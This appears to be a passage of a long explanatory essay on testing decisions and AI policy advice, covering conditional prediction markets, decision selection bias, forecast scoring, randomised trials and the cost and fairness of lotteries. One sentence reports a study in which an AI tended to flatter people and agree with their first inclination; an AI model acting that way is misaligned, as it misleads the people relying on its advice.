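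To avoid that, Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that a government should reject at random about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have approved. Rejecting a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens if it is adopted might still be biased.

A reader asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the decision being random. The bull example suggests that it would. If random and ordinary rejections count in the same market, the price gap is still about +0.186. But 80% of the random rejections happen in good times, the same share as for the bulls that the government builds, so giving random rejections their own market and comparing those two groups yields the true effect of −0.1.

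| Design, applied to the Bronze Bull | Which bets count | Price gap |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | All bets on the option taken | +0.2 |
| Coin flip in 5% of cases | All bets on the option taken | +0.185 |
| Random rejection of 5% of approved bulls | All bets on the option taken | +0.186 |
| Random rejection of 5% of approved bulls | Bets on bulls that the government builds, and bets on random rejections | −0.1 |
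| Lottery with known odds | All bets on the option taken, with payoffs divided by the odds | −0.1 |
| Coin flip in 5% of cases | Only bets in the coin-flip cases | −0.1 |

Random rejection shows only how the policy performs in circumstances where the government would approve it. If a policy helps in good times and hurts in bad ones, a government that approves it mainly in good times will learn little about the harm. Critics also note that whether a decision counts as adopting a change or rejecting one can depend on wording, since rejecting a rescue package in a financial crisis, for example, is itself a drastic policy.

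In a note added to his essay on 30 January 2026, Hanson wrote that the blogger Scott Alexander thinks he has a solution to the bias. Hanson did not assess the solution in the note.

### Bets that count only after a lottery

In the last design in the table, the organisers refund all bets unless the decision is random. For example, they could announce that in 99% of cases they will refund everyone and the government will decide as it likes after seeing the prices. In the other 1%, the government will choose by coin flip and the bets will stand. Traders then need to consider only cases in which they could learn nothing about the economy from the decision, so the prices estimate the effect of the policy itself.

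Honest traders have no reason to consider how the government uses the prices, because their bets don't count in the other 99% of cases, where it uses them. Some critics overlook this when they argue that this method fails too because traders will take that use into account.

Dishonest traders are a problem, however. Suppose two firms want a government contract that would be worth $1 million to either, and traders bet on how well each would do the work. In the 99% of cases without a lottery, the government gives the contract to the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. The worse firm can bet enough on itself to have the higher price, which raises its chance of winning in this way from about 20% to about 79%. That increase is worth $594,000. Its bets count only when the lottery selects it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could therefore stake almost $119 million on itself and still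 break even, even if it expected to lose the whole stake whenever the bets counted.

Other traders could profit by betting against the firm, but they would have to tie up a lot of money for a tiny chance that their bets count. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and an honest trader knows it's worth 50. If her bet has only a 0.5% chance of counting, her expected profit on the 40 cents she has to deposit is a twentieth of a cent, less than she would earn in a savings account.

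The organisers could let traders bet on credit and bill them only if the bets count. But traders who lost might not pay, and people who can avoid paying for their losses have less reason to bet carefully.

Lottery collateral is a more promising answer. A provider sells claims that pay out only if the lottery selects that option. A claim to 40 cents with a 0.5% chance of payment should cost about a fifth of a cent. The trader deposits this claim instead of her own 40 cents. If her bet counts, the claim covers the price of the contract. If it doesn't, she loses only the fifth of a cent. Her expected profit is still a twentieth of a cent, but that is now 25% of what she spent.

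The provider may not need large reserves either. If the organisers run 100 markets with two options each, and draw one option in one market for the lottery, only one of the 200 claims will pay. Selling all 200 at a fifth of a cent each raises 40 cents, exactly enough to cover the one that pays.

This makes it as cheap to correct a price as to distort it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Somebody has to study the two firms, and because the bets so seldom count, the total amount at stake must be large enough to reward that work. A provider that sold claims for hundreds of unrelated government decisions would also need a lottery that everyone trusted.

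Another defence of futarchy is that real markets already contain some of this randomness, because leaders sometimes ignore prices or act on a whim. For example, share prices fell when President Trump announced tariffs in 2025, even though traders thought he might reverse them if prices fell. But acting on a whim isn't the same as deciding by lottery. A leader who imposes tariffs on impulse may be more likely to do other impulsive things, so traders can still learn from the decision about other things that affect the outcome. Even if a few decisions are truly random, this barely reduces the bias when bets on all the other decisions also count.

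### Betting on a clue instead of the outcome

The organisers can avoid the problem by paying traders to predict something that doesn't depend on the decision. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a company that has to choose between two product lines. The manager has a secret clue about one of them, such as the result of a private test, and experts bet on what it is. She can score their forecasts without launching either product, so she is always free to choose the one that looks best.

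In their simulations, the clue is favourable with a probability of 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If the experts think that success has a probability *s*, they should therefore give a favourable clue a probability of

1/3 + *s*/3.

A forecast of 60% for the clue implies an 80% chance of success. The researchers trained software agents to trade this way, and the resulting decisions were about as good as those of a statistical model with access to all the agents' information.

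A manager who has no secret clue can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, or can compare reports from two people who can't confer. In each case, the clue has to be independent evidence. If a ministry used its AI system's recommendation as the secret clue, traders would earn money by predicting what the AI recommended, including its mistakes. They could easily do this by asking a similar model, which would probably share many of its errors.

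### Logic and frequency

Several of these disputes are about logic, so their answers don't depend on how governments or traders behave. When the organisers refund bets on the option not taken, prices that reflect traders' true beliefs are conditional expectations, which can rank two policies in the wrong order. This can happen even when the market decides which policy is adopted. But the method of Chen and co-authors both reveals a policy's effect and lets a government act on it, if traders have no outside interest in the decision. This disproves the strongest claim against futarchy, that no system of payoffs can do both.

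Hanson and his critics differ mainly over how often the bias would change a decision. The formula for the Bronze Bull shows what this depends on. If good and bad times are equally likely, and the government adopts a harmful policy in a share *a* of good times and 1 − *a* of bad times, the prices recommend the policy when

*D* × (2*a* − 1) is greater than the harm it does.

Suppose employment is 4 points higher in a boom than in a recession, and an increase in the minimum wage lowers employment by half a point. The prices would make the increase look beneficial even if the government adopted it in only 57% of booms and 43% of recessions. If the increase lowered employment by 3 points, the prices would make it look beneficial only if the government adopted it in nearly 90% of booms and hardly any recessions. The bias is therefore most dangerous for policies whose effects are small compared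 with the outcome's normal ups and downs, which probably includes most economic policy. Hanson's view that the bias rarely matters is more plausible for a narrow outcome that depends mostly on the decision, such as whether a particular bridge opens on time.

Some companies have tried conditional markets, but both sides of the debate still rely mostly on invented cases rather than evidence from real decisions. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* argues that the coin market is artificial because traders knew the exact odds and the date of the announcement. It also describes a test in which Manifold users played rock paper scissors against one opponent and used conditional markets to choose each move. They won 4–3, but players who chose at random would win such a match half the time. Hanson has said he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

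A ministry could also test its own markets for bias. It could open a second pair of markets on something that its minimum wage can hardly affect, such as employment in a distant country with a similar economy. Suppose traders forecast higher employment there too if the ministry raises its minimum wage than if it doesn't. They must then be treating the raise as a sign of good times, and the ministry would know not to read the gap between its own employment forecasts as the effect of the policy.

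## Can AI policy advice be graded by its results?

Advice on national policy is hard to grade by its results. If an AI system tells a ministry to "consider a moderate rise in the minimum wage while protecting small firms", almost any outcome will be consistent with that advice. The government may also ignore the advice or follow only part of it. And because the government runs only one country, nobody will see what would have happened under a different policy.

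Outsiders may not know whether an AI gave any advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* recounts how observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. The match doesn't prove that officials used a chatbot. Even if they did, nobody could grade the advice without a record of the effects the chatbot predicted.

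### Turning a recommendation into forecasts

A ministry can deal with the vagueness by asking the AI for probabilities before choosing a policy. Each question needs a measure, a threshold and a date. The AI should answer each question twice, once for the policy it recommends and once for the alternative. The ministry also has to define both options exactly, for example "a 10% rise on 1 April 2027" and "no rise before 2030". Otherwise, if the government chose a 4% rise, people could argue about which forecast applied.

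The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If the AI gave an event a probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right gets 0, one who is certain and wrong gets 1, and one who answers 50% gets 0.25 either way.

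Suppose the AI recommends the 10% rise and the government follows the advice.

| Event by the end of 2029 | Forecast with the rise | Forecast without it | What happened after the rise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of adults have a job | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Pay of the lowest-paid tenth grows 3% faster than prices | 90% | 30% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Youth unemployment is above 14% | 20% | 15% | Yes | 0.64 |
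| Closures of small firms rise by more than 5% | 30% | 25% | No | 0.09 |

The average score is about 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 the AI would have got by answering 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from youth unemployment. The ministry can't score the forecasts of what would happen without the rise, because the rise went ahead. If the government had rejected the advice, the ministry could have scored those forecasts instead, so it can partly grade advice even when nobody follows it.

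Four questions are far too few to judge an adviser, especially as one recession could affect all of them. Even 50 may not be enough. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time in a tournament of 50 questions. ("Perfect" presumably means knowing the true probabilities, since nobody could beat a forecaster who knew the outcomes.)

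### Accurate forecasts with the wrong causes

A good score on these questions wouldn't show that the AI can predict the policy's effect. A second AI system might also give employment a 70% chance of reaching the threshold with the rise, but only 50% without it. Both systems would get a Brier score of 0.09 on that question, even though the first estimates that the rise makes high employment less likely by 10 percentage points and the second estimates that it makes it more likely by 20. The government has to choose between these two estimates, and the score can't distinguish them.

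Collecting forecasts for many countries, some of which raised the minimum wage and some of which didn't, would help. But the decision selection bias that distorts conditional markets also affects a single forecaster. An AI could forecast outcomes accurately for both groups, and the difference between its forecasts still wouldn't be the effect of the policy. The New York physician who spread typhoid with his own hands would also have scored well on accuracy, because he infected the patients he predicted would fall ill.

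Conversely, an AI might correctly judge that the rise adds half a percentage point to employment, then get a very low score because a pandemic shut half the economy. A forecasting record mostly measures how well someone predicts the economy, and a single policy usually causes only a small part of the economy's changes.

### A contest between a market and a council

In 2025, Optimism, which supports a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, tried to compare two ways of choosing which financial projects on those blockchains should get grants. A conditional market chose five projects, and Optimism's usual Grants Council chose five from the same list. Each winner got 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. Optimism judged the choices by how much each project's deposits grew over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

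Optimism announced that forecasters would bet play money and that the most successful would be eligible for real rewards. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten participants were new to Optimism's governance. Participants forecast the growth of 22 projects, assuming each would get a grant. The table shows every project that either side placed in its top five.

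| Project | Market's rank | Market's forecast of growth | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

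Deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the gap comes from the other three projects on each list, mostly from Balancer & Beets, which the council ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. Five projects picked at random from the 22 would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the market was better at picking projects.

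The market chose the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer that either side selected. Rocket Pool, which the market ranked highest, stayed at zero. Optimism thinks some forecasters confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with deposits of the token it issues. A more precise question might have prevented this confusion.

The forecasts for the five winners add up to about $239 million, which Optimism says was about $200 million too high. Forecasters expected much more growth than the projects themselves did. Optimism suggests several reasons: people who bet play money lose nothing by being too optimistic, the market's opening settings may have anchored the forecasts, and projects that wanted a grant had a reason to push up their own price.

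### Did the grants do anything?

The contest's forecasters also estimated only how much each project would grow with a grant, not how much it would grow without one, so a funder can't tell from their forecasts how much difference a grant would make. A project that would gain $50 million with or without a grant ranks above one that would gain $20 million with a grant and nothing without it.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tried to estimate afterwards, by regression discontinuity, how the grants affected deposits. Polynomial came fifth, just above the cut-off, and got a grant from the market, while Silo came sixth with almost the same forecast and didn't. At first the grants seemed to increase deposits. But the projects the market chose seem to have been growing already, and once the analysts accounted for how each project had been growing since December 2024, the estimated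 effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

The analysis compared only five funded projects with 17 others, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Its 8,514 observations were daily records of those same 22 projects and didn't increase the number of projects compared.

One participant who had voted on the council's side complained that the council was a poor control group. By this account, the council saw little more than a list of names, with no details of how each project would use the money, and some voting slots stayed blank. The council normally examines detailed plans, so the contest didn't test what it is good at. The Optimism Foundation replied that it had left the council free to run its usual process and had advised it to do so. If both accounts are true, the contest compared the market with a council making less effort than usual.

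The same participant suggested choosing projects at random as a better control. A lottery among the 22 projects would have given Optimism a fair estimate of a grant's effect and a baseline for both the market and the council. With only five grants, though, the estimate would have been very rough.

### Forecasts for both options, results for every option

The Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on another set of blockchain projects, ran a similar market in July 2025 with a better question. Traders forecast the deposits of four lending projects both with and without a $100,000 grant, and the grant went to the project with the largest difference between its two forecasts (Geer 2025). The traders used real money this time, but only 29 took part, trading just over $70,000.

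Morpho won the grant, and its deposits averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, 11.8% above the forecast. That forecast was far more accurate than Optimism's market, but the foundation chose Morpho because of the gap between two forecasts, one with the grant and one without it. Only the first can be checked. Nobody can observe what Morpho's deposits would have been without the grant, so the result doesn't show whether the grant increased them.

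Ford avoided decision selection bias by getting a result for every option. Its employees bet on whether proposed car features would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) explain in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, whatever the market price, so it never had to cancel any bets.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz could see where the traders went wrong because they had results for every feature, not only the company's favourites. Prices were much too high for most features trading below 70 cents on the dollar. Features that divided the employees seem never to have won enough support in the focus groups, though traders had given them a reasonable chance.

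The focus group was a surrogate outcome, since Ford ultimately cared about sales. *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market* reports that the company dropped an in-car vacuum and a bike carrier after weak trading. Ford counted this as a saving, but it will never know how many drivers would have paid for the vacuum. *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market* (2013), an account of running the markets, reports both strong and weak correlations between predictions and real results.

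### Forecasting the results of experiments

A ministry can test an AI's causal judgement more directly by asking it to predict the results of randomised trials. A trial's result estimates what the policy caused, so a forecaster can't do well just by knowing that governments adopt policies during economic booms.

People have some skill at predicting the results of social science research. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was a good guide to its result. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other people. Forecasters who felt more confident were less accurate, so a ministry shouldn't choose an adviser by how sure they sound.

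GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts, even for studies not yet published when its training data ended. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, asked the model to simulate how Americans would respond in each experiment, then compared the simulated groups to predict the effects. Like people, the model overestimated the size of effects. It was less accurate on 15 very large studies that each tested many treatments, but still comparable to experts.

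Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on economic research. She gave them the plans that researchers register before a study begins and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If monthly earnings have a standard deviation of $1,000, that is an error of $53. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

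The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Results with wider ranges were generally harder to predict, and she suggests that researchers concentrate on the questions behind them, particularly where an answer could change a policy.

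A median error of 0.053 is small, but so are many of the differences between policies. Suppose one policy has a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations and another 0.05. If the model's errors follow a bell curve and are independent for the two policies, it will pick the better one about two times in three. This probably understates the model's accuracy, because some of the measured error comes from the trials rather than the model.

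A trial's estimate contains chance variation, so even a perfect forecast would not match it exactly. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the square of the standard error:

(forecast − result)² − (standard error)².

For example, if the AI predicts that a scheme will raise employment by 3 points and the trial finds 1 point with a standard error of 1.5, the squared error is 4. Subtracting the squared standard error, 2.25, gives a corrected error of 1.75. The corrected error for one trial means little and can be negative, so analysts have to average it over many trials.

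Vivalt compared the models with simple rules rather than with human experts, so her study doesn't show that a ministry should replace its economists with models. Her sample also over-represents studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research that found models' forecasts of field experiments were less accurate on gender, ethnicity and social norms, all of which matter in welfare and hiring.

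### From trials to national policy

Skill at forecasting trials may not carry over to national policies such as the minimum wage. Researchers can randomise who gets a training course far more easily than a national law, and 37 of the 39 papers that Vivalt initially collected used some form of randomisation. The other two, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food stamps, compared how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy. Such studies are closer to the decisions a ministry makes, but two are too few to grade a forecaster.

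A staggered roll-out can create more cases to grade. Suppose an AI recommends a job-training scheme for forty towns, and the ministry draws lots to decide which ten start each year. Before each draw, the AI predicts how much more employment will rise in the towns that start than in those still waiting. The ministry can score the forecast a year later and, if the scheme is failing, stop it before it reaches all forty.

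This works for effects that appear within a year or so. Once the last ten towns join, no comparison group remains, so the ministry can't measure the scheme's long-term effect unless it makes some towns wait longer. People may also move or commute between towns, which would make the comparison less accurate.

### When the model has read the ending

Backtesting an AI on past policies would be much faster, since the results are already known. A ministry could describe Germany before it introduced a national minimum wage in 2015 and ask the AI what would happen to employment. But if the model was trained on recent text, that text probably includes years of research on what did happen.

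Suppose the AI has to judge whether each of 100 past policies succeeded. It has memorized the results of 40 and gets them all right, and it judges the other 60 correctly 55% of the time. It would score 73%, but on new policies it would be right only 55% of the time.

Asking the model to ignore what it learned in training is not a reliable remedy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research on this approach titled *Simulated ignorance fails*. A better test uses only results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Vivalt did this, gave the models no internet access, and asked them to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in her sample, but recognised some results from papers she had excluded because the findings were already public.

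She couldn't rule out leaks entirely. But a leak would make some forecasts suspiciously good, and the models still beat the simple rule after she removed the papers they had predicted best.

Strict cut-off dates delay tests on policies whose effects appear slowly. If a minimum-wage rise takes three years to show its effect, a ministry must wait three years after the model's training data ends to test the model on it. The ministry could instead backtest the model on obscure local policies, with names and dates removed, and compare its accuracy before and after the cut-off date. A sharp fall after that date would suggest that the model had memorised earlier outcomes.

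Backtesting also can't show what would have happened under a different policy. The "right answer" about a past national policy is an estimate by economists, who may still disagree about it. An AI that agrees with the best-known paper may be repeating that paper's mistakes.

### Giving advice to some people and not others

Researchers can give an AI adviser to a random half of a group and compare how the two halves do, instead of grading each recommendation. Otis, Clarke and colleagues did this for five months with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

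The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be only about 2.5%, which a trial could easily miss.

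Both sets of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they chose to follow. The trial therefore measured the advice and the user's judgement together, much as trials with caseworkers do. To test the suggestions alone, researchers would have to pick some at random and persuade the owners to follow them.

Similar trials now involve officials. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports on a randomised trial in 118 courts with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Clearing cases faster is valuable where 2.26 million are pending, but it doesn't show that the rulings are right. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with staff who decide benefit claims, and suggests that AI may reduce the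 differences between them. That is welcome if they agree on the right answer, but they could also be making the same mistake.

Advice can also impress people without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people consider a donation with an AI, with another person or alone. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. In contrast, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 types of decision, found that talking to an AI made choices less polarised on average, even though the AI tended to flatter people and agree with their first inclination.

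### Do forecasts change decisions?

Grading an adviser is useful only if someone acts on the grade or on the forecasts, and in 2026 people who work on forecasting disagreed publicly about whether anyone does. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) of 6,797 potentially useful prediction markets found that those on policy were often accurate, but found little sign that decision-makers used them. The forecasting website Metaculus has published conditional forecasts of what policies would do, but few people have used them. The Asterisk author, who runs a company that sells AI forecasting, argues that people will prefer to get forecasts from chatbots, which can also explain them.

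Other critics say that after years of tournaments and platforms, supporters should be able to name decisions that forecasts improved. Defenders answer that many of the decisions are confidential, and that forecasts, like other research, often influence decisions indirectly. The critics reply that influence isn't the same as improvement, which is fair, since a forecast can also persuade a government to make a mistake.

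In a few public examples, a forecast changed a plan. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe how Google failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, while employees bet heavily against the hire in the company's internal market. A senior manager told staff that the betting had prompted a rethink, and Google filled the post that quarter.

This example also shows a problem with scoring. Suppose the market had given the hire a 10% chance that quarter. Its Brier score would be 0.81, close to the worst possible, even though this was probably the most useful forecast the market ever made. Forecasters could avoid the penalty by predicting what would happen if the plan stayed the same, but nobody can score that forecast once the manager changes the plan.

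A lottery for access to forecasts and evidence could show whether they change what officials do. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a registered trial that will test whether access to an AI research tool leads Sri Lankan officials to use more evidence in making policy. The trial is due to end in January 2028. Its main measures are the officials' attitudes, their own reports of how they work, and how much they use the tool, so even a clear success would not show whether their policies turned out better.

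## What do these methods cost, and who pays?

Tests that don't change real decisions are usually cheap. An employer can send a language model thousands of fictitious applications for the price of a meal. But if the employer hires 180 people the model rejected, it has to pay their wages whether or not they can do the job.

### The price of a test

Gao and colleagues sent each model 48,048 requests to test for racial bias, and each answer was a single word. Developers usually pay for a model by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If each request used 500 tokens at $1 per million, testing one model would cost about $24.

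Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to real employers. If each took ten minutes of work at $20 an hour, the labor would cost about $280,000. Software can fill in many of the forms, but researchers still need working phone numbers and email addresses for thousands of fictitious applicants. Employers also spend time on the applications without having agreed to take part. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each one, the total is about 2,800 hours. This method shows how whole companies treat applicants, while the $24 test covers only the model.

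The main expense of randomly auditing benefit decisions is investigators' time. Suppose an audit takes eight hours at $50 an hour, or $400. The smallest American states, which must audit at least 360 unemployment payments and 450 refusals a year, would each spend about $324,000. Together, the states complete about 46,000 audits, which would cost $18.5 million, or roughly 50 cents for every $1,000 of benefits.

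A long-term trial can be cheap to run if it uses existing records. The Swiss refugee trial used results from an asylum register, and officers would have had to place the refugees anyway. The larger burden may fall on the comparison group, which misses the algorithm's benefit. The algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points over three years, or about 0.8 months per case. Across roughly 1,000 cases in the comparison group, that is 66 years of work, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 130 years. Nobody knew about this benefit beforehand, and without the trial the agency might not have used the algorithm at all.

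| Method | Main expense | Decisions the test may make worse | Burden on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pass-through | Recruits who do badly | Those made by lottery | Some people get jobs they can't do, and may displace others |
| Random audit | Investigators' time | None | Interviews and paperwork, and perhaps a demand for repayment |
| Long-term follow-up | Storing and linking records | None, unless a comparison group goes without the AI | Less privacy |
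| Correspondence audit | Preparing and sending applications | None | Recruiters' time, unless the audit tests only the software |
| Conditional prediction market | A subsidy for traders, and interest on their stakes | None, unless a lottery makes some decisions | Losses for traders, who choose to take part |

### Paying traders for what they know

A market on the effects of a minimum wage may attract few traders, who could then struggle to find anyone to bet against. The sponsor can solve this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a stated price. Hanson designed the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule.

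Each contract pays $1 if its outcome happens. Write *n* for the number of possible outcomes and *q*ᵢ for the number of contracts that traders have bought on outcome *i*. By then, traders have paid a total of

*b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*)) − *b* × ln *n*.

The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger *b* means that each purchase moves the price less. If outcome *i* happens, the sponsor owes *q*ᵢ dollars. The first term in the formula is always at least *q*ᵢ, so the sponsor can never lose more than

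*b* × ln *n*.

If *b* is $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most about $6,900 on a yes-or-no question and $23,000 on a question with ten possible answers. A sponsor that runs one market for each policy option risks this loss only in the market for the option the government chooses, because everyone in the other markets gets a refund.

That subsidy pays for little research. Suppose a yes-or-no market starts at 50%, and a trader's research convinces her that the true chance is 60%. She buys 4,055 contracts for $2,231, which moves the price to 60%. If she is right, her average profit is only about $200. For her to recover $5,000 in research costs on average, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $250,000, which would bring the maximum loss to about $173,000.

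Traders also forgo interest while their money is tied up. In the earlier example, a trader paid $74.20 for a contract that she expected to pay $75 in three years. That money would have earned $9.26 in a savings account at 4% a year, so she had no reason to buy. The most she should have paid was about $66.70, and a ministry that read this price as a forecast would underestimate employment by more than eight percentage points.

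Comparing two markets removes much of this distortion, because the interest lowers both prices by the same proportion. But traders still have little reason to correct a small mistake in either price. The organisers could pay interest on the stakes, which would cost about $125,000 on $1 million over three years. Play money avoids the problem, but gives people less reason to forecast carefully.

### What a hiring lottery costs

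The cost of a holdout is

share randomised × cases × average loss per case.

In the earlier example, an AI tool refused 9,000 applicants and the employer admitted 2% of them by lottery. About 70% of the people the tool accepted did well in the job, compared with 30% of those admitted by lottery. Suppose each recruit who does badly costs the employer $10,000 more than one who does well, and that the lottery recruits fill places that accepted applicants would otherwise have taken. Each lottery place then costs the employer 40% of $10,000 on average, or $4,000, and the whole lottery costs

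0.02 × 9,000 × $4,000 = $720,000.

The average loss per case depends on how good the tool is. If recruits chosen by lottery do as well as everyone else, the employer loses almost nothing and learns that it has been paying for a useless tool. The lottery causes large losses only if the tool works, and the employer can then make later lotteries smaller.

To decide whether the information is worth $720,000, the employer has to estimate how much it will improve later decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lottery reveals a fault the vendor can correct, and that correcting it would raise the success rate of later recruits by two percentage points. The correction would be worth $200 per recruit, so the lottery is worth $20 on average for each later recruit. It pays for itself after

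$720,000 ÷ $20 = 36,000 recruits.

An employer that hires 1,000 people a year would need 36 years to recover the cost, far longer than it would keep the tool. But if 100 employers of that size used the same model, together they would recover it in a little over four months. A fault does more harm in a widely used model, so finding it is worth more.

However, each of the 100 employers would prefer that a different employer run the lottery. If the vendor ran it for all of them and added the cost to its fees, each would pay $7,200.

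Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, studied a similar trade-off in health care. Their main example is a model that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high estimated risk, which prevents some cases. If developers retrain the model on these women's records, it will underestimate the risk for similar women, because the records don't show what would have happened without the aspirin.

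The researchers propose withholding the score from a random group of patients, whose doctors treat them as they would have done before the score existed. The developers then retrain the model on this group. If *n* of *N* patients are in the holdout, the total cost is

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but makes the score more accurate for everyone else.

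Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost doesn't have to grow faster than *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of people who use the score. If a thousand times as many people use it, the total cost has to rise to at most about 100 times its original level, and the cost per person falls to about a tenth. Their theory is about risk scores rather than hiring tools, but it supports the same conclusion about widely used models.

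### Is it fair to let chance decide?

A calculation like this can show that a lottery's benefits outweigh its harms on average, but the people harmed may get none of the benefits. A jobseeker whom the lottery excludes loses income now so that strangers can get better decisions later. She usually hasn't agreed to take part. She can also reasonably expect an employer to base a rejection on her merits as a candidate rather than on a random draw.

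The usual reply is that an organisation that adopts an untested tool is also experimenting on people, but without a comparison group, and may learn nothing. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further, arguing that not using a holdout is often unethical, because a holdout leaves only a small group without an accurate score, whereas the alternatives they consider give everyone inaccurate scores.

This argument is stronger in the medical example than in hiring, because patients in the holdout still see a doctor and get the usual care, while an applicant who loses a lottery may get nothing. The argument also assumes that the organisation will act on what it learns. If an employer runs a lottery and then ignores the results, it has disadvantaged some applicants for no benefit.

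People often object to experiments even when neither option is bad. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which nearly 6,000 people judged decisions such as how a hospital should remind doctors of safety steps. The hospital director could print a checklist on doctors' badges, display it on posters, or randomly assign patients to doctors using one method or the other to see which worked better. People often considered the experiment less appropriate than adopting either option for everyone without a test.

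An organisation can adopt a new AI system for everyone with little protest, but it may face complaints if it openly gives the system to only half the people affected to find out whether it helps. Some of this reaction may be reasonable, since people may suspect that the experimenter already knows which option is better, but it also gives organisations a reason not to test.

### Lotteries between similar candidates

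A lottery is easier to justify when nobody can tell which candidate is better. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes how research funders already use such lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using them in 2013, followed by the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, among others.

The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the funding line and rejects those whose whole range lies below it. Proposals whose range includes the line enter a lottery for the remaining money.

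Drawing lots can make sense when an employer is unsure which candidate is better. An employer with one job and two candidates might believe that the first deserves a score between 60 and 75 and the second between 65 and 80. If it always picks the second, it will miss the better candidate whenever the first is better. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever that is. Goldberg and colleagues developed a method that applies this idea to thousands of candidates, with odds set to give the best result in the worst case.

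But they also prove that a lottery is unnecessary if the decision-maker knows how scores relate to quality. The employer could then always pick the candidate more likely to be better, and a coin toss could never do better on average. This proof covers only the quality of the people selected now and leaves out the value of the evidence from a lottery, which can improve later decisions.

Fairness and learning can require different lotteries. A lottery between similar candidates is relatively easy to defend, but an employer that wants to learn about people with very low scores has to accept some applicants it has reason to think are worse.

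### Extra acceptances and random refusals

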